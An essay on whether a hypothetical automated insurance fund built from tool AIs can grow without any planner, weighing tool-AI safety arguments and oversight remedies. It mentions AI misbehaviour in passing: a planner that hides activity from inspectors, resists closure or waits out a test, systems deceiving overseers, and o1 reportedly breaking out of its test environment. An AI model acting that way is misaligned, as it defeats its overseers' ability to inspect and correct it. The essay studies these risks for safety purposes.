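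Part of the case for group agents comes from social science. Economists explain firms' behaviour by their goals, and theorists of international relations often do the same for states. List argues that if we can't explain an organization's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has them.

The other part concerns voting. Suppose the fund is run by a board of three, who all agree that it should aim to grow if and only if many people lack insurance and a larger fund could insure them cheaply.

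| Member | Many people lack insurance | A larger fund could insure them cheaply | The fund should aim to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for growth and a majority rejects the conclusion. A board that has to act on its views can't adopt the majority opinion on every question. One solution is to vote only on the reasons and derive the conclusion from them. The board then aims to grow, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

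With a third reason, the board can even adopt a goal that none of its members holds. Suppose growth also requires that the ministry can afford it, and each member rejects a different one of the three reasons. Every reason still passes by two votes to one, so the board adopts growth as a goal. Formal results support the general point that a group can't always stay consistent if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that question.

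Software could replace the members. List describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on "social" hardware instead of electronics. Three programs could each judge the reasons, and a fourth could combine their answers and record growth as the fund's aim. An investigator who inspected the first three programs would find no preference for a larger fund. But if other programs then chose their actions to achieve that aim, the institution as a whole would be planning the growth.

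The original fund has no such record. Its forecasting model represents demand, but nothing in the fund represents a preferred size. The budget rule and the fund's 10% sales advantage also fully explain its growth, so we don't need to assume it has a goal. A thermostat comes closer to meeting List's conditions, because its set temperature is something like a goal.

Not everyone accepts that groups can be agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronize their intentions. On that account, a fund with no people would presumably have no intentions to synchronize.

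### Does it help to call it an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside a system. Taking the intentional stance towards something means assuming it has beliefs and goals and using them to predict its behaviour. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. People and complex animals pass this test, but the solar system fails because physics predicts its behaviour better.

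Saying that a thermostat "wants the room at 20°C" predicts what it will do, but so does a short description of its switch. Saying that the fund "wants to grow" predicts that it will recover from a cut, but the budget rule predicts this too and also gives the size of the recovery each year. Korinek and Balwit use a similar test and accept that it gives no sharp boundary. For example, they might call a robot an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when someone recycles it.

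List thinks a system must actually meet his three conditions to be an agent, so he treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how behaviour can mislead. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for blocking the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

### Changing what actions do

This example leads to their own criterion, that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

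0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. Heading right then works only 30% of the time, and heading left works 70%. A mouse that has learned this and wants cheese will head left, but a clockwork mouse will keep heading right.

Like the clockwork mouse, a thermostat can't adjust if the heating starts to work differently. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

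The ministry could test whether the fund aims to grow by reversing the budget rule, so that a fund loses budget if it sells more policies per pound than the others. An agent that aimed to grow would try to sell fewer policies. The fund's programs would carry on as before, and if the penalty mirrored the old reward, the fund's share of the budget would fall from 16% to 14.8% and then 13.6%. If the officials noticed, they would probably change the rule again to keep farms insured. The fund and its officials together would then pass the test, but they would have adapted to protect farms, not to grow.

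The fund's accounting rule, which gives each activity as much money as it brought in the year before, is a harder case. If cottages started to lose money, the rule would move money away from them, which looks like adaptation. But Kenton and colleagues add that a real decision stops responding to an outcome once the decision can no longer affect that outcome. Suppose the ministry pays £20,000 a year into the cottage account regardless of what the fund spends on cottages. An agent seeking money would have no reason to spend anything there. The rule would still spend £20,000, or £30,000 if the ministry raised the payment to that amount, so it fails the test.

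Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on where one draws its boundary. Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a program by trial and error as an agent, but usually not the finished program. A ministry that enlarges whichever funds sell most is a little like a slow training process. If it enlarged the funds that sold least instead, those funds would come to dominate, even if no individual fund changed. On this reading, a population under selection might count as an agent even though nothing in it plans ahead.

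The method also isn't always a reliable way to count agents. It counts a person and a robot as one agent when they have exactly the same goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. It therefore can't show whether the intelligence officials and their hacking tool are one agent or two.

### An agent among the tools

The same criterion can reveal an agent that an investigator has missed. The part of the fund most likely to be one is the program that tries different lists of property to insure and keeps whichever gives the smallest forecasting error. If adding property increased the error, the program would remove property instead. If the list had no effect on the error, the program would not favor a longer one. It meets both parts of the criterion, so it is a very simple agent that aims at accuracy.

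The growth the program causes is still unplanned, but a more capable program might work out that larger funds make smaller errors and try to enlarge this one. It would then be pursuing growth as a means to accuracy, as instrumental convergence predicts.

Two harmless-looking programs can also form an agent together. Kenton and colleagues analyze a common design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic only tries to predict accurately, and the actor only acts on its predictions, yet together they try to get more reward. Anyone who left the actor's agency out of the analysis would miss this. In the fund, two programs would seek money together, though neither would alone, if one estimated how much money each possible bid would win and the other submitted the bid with the highest estimate.

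Training data can create a less obvious link. Some researchers proposed making recommendation systems safer by having them maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. This was supposed to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model learned from past users, its predictions already reflect how recommendations influence people, so the system would still adapt to that influence. Something similar could happen to the fund's bid-writing program, which learned only to match the ministry's template. If officials rewrote the template each year to resemble the most successful bids, the program would gradually learn what wins money.

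### Measuring goals

Instead of a yes or no, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the simplest case, a mouse chooses between left and right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If *a* is the proportion of choices that lead to the cheese, the score is

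ln 2 + *a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*)

A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always heads for it scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the goal.

A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly would also score 0.69. It would score the same if someone reversed the heater so that every decision was wrong, because the measure counts reliably defeating a goal as no less goal-directed than reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score instead.

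The fund's score depends on which years one observes. Suppose the fund adds a new kind of property in 80% of years, whether or not this will increase its budget. If adding property would increase the budget in half the years and reduce it in the other half, assuming that the fund seeks a larger budget does not help predict its choices, so the score is zero. But if an observer sees only years in which adding property would increase the budget, the same habit scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also warn that a low score may only mean that the investigator measured the wrong goal.

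*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a system's behaviour would be under a more goal-directed way of generating behaviour with how likely it would be under a less goal-directed one.

| Test | Thermostat | Insurance fund |
|---|---|---|
| List's three conditions | Arguably passes, if its set temperature is a goal | Fails, because nothing represents a preferred size |
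| Intentional stance | Predicts well but adds little | Predicts recovery from a cut, but not the response to a reversed rule |
| Causal criterion | Fails alone, passes with its designers | Fails as a seeker of growth |
| Predictive score | 0.69 | 0 or 0.19 in the example, depending on the years observed |

Behaviour can also mislead when a system lacks the ability to reach its goal, or behaves well only because this is useful for now. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move through a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

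Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the moves the model was planning. The same method might reveal that a bid-writing model was planning for a larger budget. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had given the model its goal, and people searching for a goal that nobody had noticed would not have that advantage.

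Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They ask whether a mouse that approaches cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One could similarly ask whether a program wants more policies, more money or a larger fund. The calculations for measuring goals also quickly become impractical when several agents respond to one another.

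In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then used other programs to identify, from each network's internal settings, which task it had learned, and the programs did no better than chance. This result suggests that an investigator shouldn't expect to find a goal stored in one recognizable place. It doesn't rule out inspection in general, since Arghal and colleagues did find useful information in a model's activity while it worked.

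### What foresight adds

A planner can respond to something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the ministry announces that in two years it will close any fund that insures holiday cottages. Under the accounting rule, a fund that spends £13,000 on cottages now would be spending about £15,700 when it closed. A group agent that wanted to survive might stop insuring cottages until the inspectors had left, save money for a legal challenge, or offer the ministry a compromise. A selected tendency can't do any of this in response to a first threat, because it depends on what has already worked.

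Even so, selection can produce something that resembles hiding. Imagine 100 automated funds that insure cottages, five of which happen to label them "rural buildings". Each year, inspectors close half of the funds whose records mention cottages. After five years, only about three of the other 95 funds remain, along with all five that used the "rural buildings" label. Most of the surviving funds are hard to detect, although none tried to hide. If no fund had used that label, the inspections would eventually have closed them all, whereas a planner could have invented the label as soon as it heard about the inspectors.

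Whether there is an agent also affects who is to blame. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been sloppy at every level, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap. If an automated fund isn't an agent, holding the fund itself responsible makes little sense, and only the people who designed, authorized or ran it can be blamed.

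One could reply that the label "agent" matters little if the effects are the same. A farmer who has lost insurance is just as badly off if nobody planned it. Korinek and Balwit would judge whether a system serves society partly by the harm it does to outsiders, which can be the same with or without a planner. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating AI systems in realistic settings and observing how their behaviour persists or changes, without first deciding what the systems want.

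This is right about the harm, and often about the remedy, since repealing the budget rule might stop either kind of growth. But two funds that have grown identically for ten years may respond differently to the first attempt to close them, and it may be impossible to predict this from their past behaviour. The ministry could announce a closure as a test. If a fund tried to protect itself, that would be strong evidence of planning. If it did nothing, that would be weaker evidence against it, because a capable planner might recognize the test and wait.

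## What does this mean for the safety case for tool AI?

A capable planner might recognize a test and wait until it is over. Supporters of tool AI hope to avoid this problem by not building planners at all, but they have mostly considered single AI systems. If an institution made of tool AIs could grow without a planner, their arguments may show less than they seem to.

### How the proposal developed

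Karnofsky (2012) made an early case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend an institute that hoped to build an AI agent with safe goals. He thought such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the argument that its goals were safe. In his view, launching it would mean risking everything on a complicated, untested theory.

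Karnofsky's alternative was something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. A tool in this sense calculates which action would maximize some quantity and summarizes the calculation for a user, while an agent does the calculation and also carries out the action. Most software keeps calculation and execution separate, so programmers could leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought that even a very general AI could work this way. Users could inspect its reasoning and run small trials, and it would have no reason to trick them.

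In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to all advanced AI, describing it as a growing set of services, such as translation, vision, engineering design and the development of new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, while each task stayed limited in scope and time. A superb translation system might need to know history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only translate text. Drexler also argued that strong optimization can make a system safer. Abilities that a task doesn't require cost money, so developers who care about cost will tend to remove them, just as racing car designers leave out passenger seats.

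The "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is a more specific design. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one takes three more bits to write down. If each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, the shorter theory gets 8/9 of the total and the longer one 1/9. If only the longer theory predicts that a new drug will be harmful, a system that weighs both theories would report an 11% chance of harm, while a system that used only the more probable theory would report no chance of harm.

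In principle, each question has one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. More computing power should bring the system's answers closer to the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues propose using the system to speed up research, to help build smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

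Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes a system without memory that estimates how likely statements are to be true. He hopes it could eventually provide a foundation for safe agents, so tools may be only a stage in his plan. According to a summary of one of his talks in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so a dangerous one is unlikely to emerge by accident. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case, with a mathematical framework for an honest predictor that has no goals of its own.

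### The argument as premises

A simple version of the safety case runs as follows:

1. Dangerous resource-seeking comes only from systems that plan.
2. Tools do not plan.
3. Tools do not start to plan when people connect them.
4. A world of tools is therefore free of dangerous resource-seeking.

Premise 3 often goes unstated. The earlier example, in which one program predicts rewards and another acts on the predictions, shows how this premise can fail. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, an online essay, asks whether components with little agency could combine into a system with a lot, and leaves the question open. Drexler thought researchers should watch for agent-like behaviour in connected services, since no sharp line separates agents from everything else.

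An agentless drive would instead contradict premise 1, but not premises 2 and 3, because the insurance fund gathers money even though no part or combination of parts plans to.

Drexler had already accepted much of this. He argued that a system of services would tend to preserve itself, improve its technology and acquire resources because of local incentives. For example, people keep software that provides a valuable service and scrap the rest. He called these tendencies tropisms, the word for responses such as a plant's growth towards light, and said that attributing a will to them would be like attributing one to an ecosystem or an economy. However, the comparison with an economy only partly supports the idea of a drive without agents, since an economy contains many people who want money.

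Whether an agentless drive defeats premise 1 also depends on what "dangerous" means. The fund did its most serious harm when, as its total budget was shrinking, it abandoned the farms that flood most often. That is bad for those farmers, but far from the loss of human control that tool AI is meant to prevent.

Bengio and colleagues make a narrower claim than premise 1. They think a system needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world and goals of its own to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one of these would mitigate most kinds of loss of control. The dangers include systems deceiving overseers, pretending to accept new goals and seizing control of the source of their own rewards. An agentless drive wouldn't involve doing any of these deliberately, so the narrower claim still holds. But that doesn't show that an institution made of tools is safe to leave alone.

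### What happens after the tool answers

Karnofsky's safeguard was the person who reads the output and decides what to do. In the fund, other programs read the output instead. The forecast goes into a bid, and the bid goes to a ministry that applies a formula. Each program still only returns an answer, but the institution acts on those answers, which is the step Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out. A system administrator who commented on his post described routinely writing a program that answers a question and, once it is reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

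Correct answers to individual users can add up to a bad result for all of them. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it describes, and can make it worse through Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars. The drivers split evenly, and everyone takes 65 minutes. Then a very short link is built that lets drivers use both narrow roads. An app that finds each driver's fastest route will eventually send all 4,000 that way, and the journey takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching to a wide road alone, because that trip would take 85 minutes.

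A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose 2,000 farmers would buy insurance, and the ministry pays the fund to sell exactly as many policies as its model forecasts. Forecasts of 500 and 1,500 would then both prove correct. Bengio and colleagues worry that a pure predictor could in effect choose among such forecasts. They propose asking about an imagined world in which the prediction has no influence. Here, one could ask how many policies farmers would buy if the budget did not depend on the forecast.

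This would remove one source of growth, but the fund in the original example could grow even if its predictor were proven honest, because the budget rule rewards the fund that sells most per pound. The rarity of agentic predictors also doesn't show that growth-prone institutions will stay rare. If one fund in a million follows a growth-prone rule and its resources double every month relative to those of all the others combined, it will hold half the sector's resources after about 20 months.

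Guardrails have a similar gap if they check one decision at a time. Suppose a guardrail blocks any decision with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and each new policy has a 0.01% chance. The guardrail would approve them all, but if the risks are independent, 10,000 policies would have a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. To catch this, somebody would have to ask the predictor about the rule itself, for example how likely the rule is to take the fund beyond farms within 20 years. A Scientist AI could be very useful for answering such questions.

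### An easier problem than a planner

Supporters of tool AI can reasonably reply that they would much rather face a drive without an agent than an agent that wants resources. The fund can't prepare for a correction that hasn't happened yet, so officials can try again if they fail. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four will succeed. An agent that plans, however, could learn from the first attempt and make the next three harder.

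The growth should also be easier to see, because no program has a goal that falsifying the accounts would serve. Drexler expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, which would give researchers experience with small failures before they met large ones. But accurate accounts help only if somebody reads them, and selection can favour institutions that are hard to inspect, as it did with the funds that happened to label cottages "rural buildings".

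Agentless growth would not necessarily be slow. Spending on holiday cottages grows by 10% a year because the ministry raises it by 10% in each budget and sets budgets once a year. If an automated system applied the same rule every month, and customers and money kept pace, spending would more than triple in a year. An institution with no planner could therefore grow faster than a committee that meets every spring could respond.

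### Growth without an off switch

Critics can point out that an agent gives its overseers something to switch off. Turning off the fund's forecasting model would achieve little if the ministry bought another one. The ministry can still switch off the fund, in a sense, by repealing the budget rule. A market of automated firms in several countries has no equivalent, because if an owner shut down one firm, its customers would go to rivals, and no single government could change the conditions for all the firms.

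People may also come to depend on the fund's growth. Suppose that in year 20 the fund has £12,000 of fixed costs to spread over £113,600 of spending, which adds about 11p to each pound. If the ministry ended the cottage insurance, the same costs would be spread over £80,000 of farm insurance and add 15p to each pound. Farmers with no interest in holiday cottages would then have a reason to defend the cottage insurance.

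The fund would gain protectors who can plan, though it did nothing to recruit them. This weakens the advocates' reply, because a drive that cannot plot against correction may benefit from people who can. It also limits the critics' argument, since the resistance would then involve agents.

Dependence can also affect knowledge. One commenter on Karnofsky's post accepted that driving directions are probably harmless but worried about people following large, complicated plans they don't understand.

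### When tools become agents

The better-known objection to tool AI is that people won't keep using tools. Gwern argues that agents will win because they are both more profitable and more intelligent. The economic part uses Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest step limits a process. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

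1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If the person accounts for half the time a process takes, software that is 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster. A trading firm in that position would be under great pressure to remove the person. Gwern also describes chess players who teamed up with computers. They at first chose most of the moves themselves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and eventually mostly added mistakes.

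Gwern argues that agents can be more intelligent than tools because choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can decide which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by taking no action, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as any tool. This shows that agents could be more capable, but a buyer who also cares about safety might still prefer the tool.

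Other writers describe different routes to the same result. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a tool AI can offer may involve using it as an agent, because it is one of its owner's most valuable resources. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever the engineers intended. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

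Gwern's objection is about whether a world of tools would last. An agentless drive to expand would be a problem even if it did. A perfectly enforced ban on agents would resolve Gwern's objection, but the insurance fund would keep growing. Repealing the budget rule would stop the fund's growth without making firms any less eager to buy agents.

Drexler partly answered the economic argument by distinguishing tactical decisions, such as steering a car, where speed matters most, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options, and he expected senior people to keep the choice for themselves. Tools and agents may also specialize, with a large predictive model supplying most of the intelligence and a simpler agent using its answers. But that arrangement would still include agents, with tools as components.

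By late 2026, agents are an ordinary commercial product. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio thought AI systems' agentic abilities had "progressed in an exponential way" over the previous year. He had earlier called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". Critics of the Scientist AI plan worry that it will arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

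The amount of work agents do compared with tools is harder to estimate, partly because the same kind of model can serve as either. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis* gives a coding assistant that suggests the next few lines an agency score of about 0.25. A system that writes, runs and corrects its own code gets about 0.6, though the underlying model may be similar. Search engines score about 0.1 and databases about 0.05. These scores are rough judgements, but the examples illustrate that powerful tools are still in use alongside agents.

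Premise 2 therefore describes only part of the present world. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours agents, and think the only solution is global coordination. They hope a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make governments more willing to regulate the rest. If that worked, more institutions would consist mainly of tools, and the structure of those institutions would matter more.

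### Remedies for institutions

Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough. He told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands", and LawZero has paired its research with a board to help govern it. The board mainly protects against people who want power. Countering an agentless drive would require changes to budgets, approvals and reviews, and the evidence for these changes is still mostly indirect.

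One change would be to evaluate whole institutions as well as the models inside them. The experiments by Shen and colleagues support this, since teams sometimes behaved worse than single agents running the same model. But some measures would miss the problem. The Strong Tools essay proposes tracking agency scores, and the insurance fund would do well on those. Tracking its total budget could also mislead evaluators. In the earlier example with three kinds of insurance, the budget doesn't pass its starting level until year 15, so a ten-year simulation would show a fund that had shrunk. Measuring spending outside the task would reveal the problem from the first year.

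Such tests could take a lot of work. A fund with five programs, each available in three versions, has 243 possible combinations. Changing one program at a time requires only 11 tests, including the original, but would miss problems that appear only when two programs are changed together. Those 11 tests are a sensible start for a small fund. A bank or hospital system would justify more, especially after a major update.

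Limits on automatic reinvestment restrict growth more directly. The ministry could let each activity keep last year's budget but require a person to approve any increase, or it could allow only a small automatic rise. The table compares these limits with expiry dates for the cottage budget, which starts at £5,000 and would otherwise grow by 10% a year.

| Rule for the cottage budget | Spending in year 20 |
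|---|---|
| No limit | £33,600 |
| Automatic growth of at most 3% a year | £9,000 |
| No growth without approval, and nobody approves any | £5,000 |
| Expires every five years, but a program renews it | £33,600 |
| Expires after five years, and nobody renews it | £0 |

These figures follow from the assumptions and are not evidence that the limits would work in practice. A limit would also hold back growth that people need. If floods became more common and demand for farm insurance rose 5% a year, a budget frozen for three years would fall about 9% short of demand over that period.

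In a competitive market, a firm that accepted such a limit alone would probably fall behind its competitors. In the earlier example, the low reinvestors ended up about a seventh the size of the high reinvestors. A regulator would therefore have to apply the limit to the whole sector, and firms might move their spending somewhere the limit doesn't cover. For a public fund with one sponsor, the limit is probably the easiest remedy to try.

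Expiry dates have a longer but discouraging record. Most US agencies that faced sunset reviews survived them, and several states gave up the reviews because they took so much time. Growth between reviews makes the task harder. An activity that grows by 10% a year is 61% larger after five years, so reviewers would have to close about 38% of such activities each time just to keep their total size steady. Expiry would work better alongside a limit on growth. It could also leave farms without cover in the middle of a wet winter because somebody forgot to sign a form.

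Another option is to separate roles, so that the program proposing a new kind of policy can't also approve it. Drexler argued that collusion among AI systems is hard when the systems are numerous and diverse and each sees only the information it needs. Waites's document-writing system applied a similar principle and caught many unsupported claims, although there was no controlled comparison. But the programs in the insurance fund just pass on their outputs without colluding, so separating them would change nothing unless one of them checked each proposal against the fund's task and could block it.

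The main drawbacks of using a checker are extra computing, delay and wrong refusals. If a checker wrongly blocked 5% of 4,000 farm policies, 200 farmers would wait for a person to review their cases. A second checker would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. If each checker misses 10% of the proposals that go beyond the task, two independent checkers would both miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model might miss nearly the same 10%.

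Finally, every automated institution could have a named human owner who answers for its size and scope. This would help settle who is to blame in cases like the ferry disaster, but it would do less to prevent growth. Gwern describes signs that operational pressure was turning the human overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps. An owner who spends two minutes on each of 200 decisions a day has almost seven hours of work. If the institution triples in size, the same care would take 20 hours a day, so the owner would have to skim.

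The owner would do better to review the rules that produce the decisions, such as the budget formula and the list of eligible property, and would need the authority to suspend them. For a small fund, that might take a few days a year, plus the cost of keeping someone who still understands flood insurance. The ministry should also avoid paying the owner more when the fund grows, because that would give the owner a strong reason to plan for growth in an institution that otherwise has no planner.
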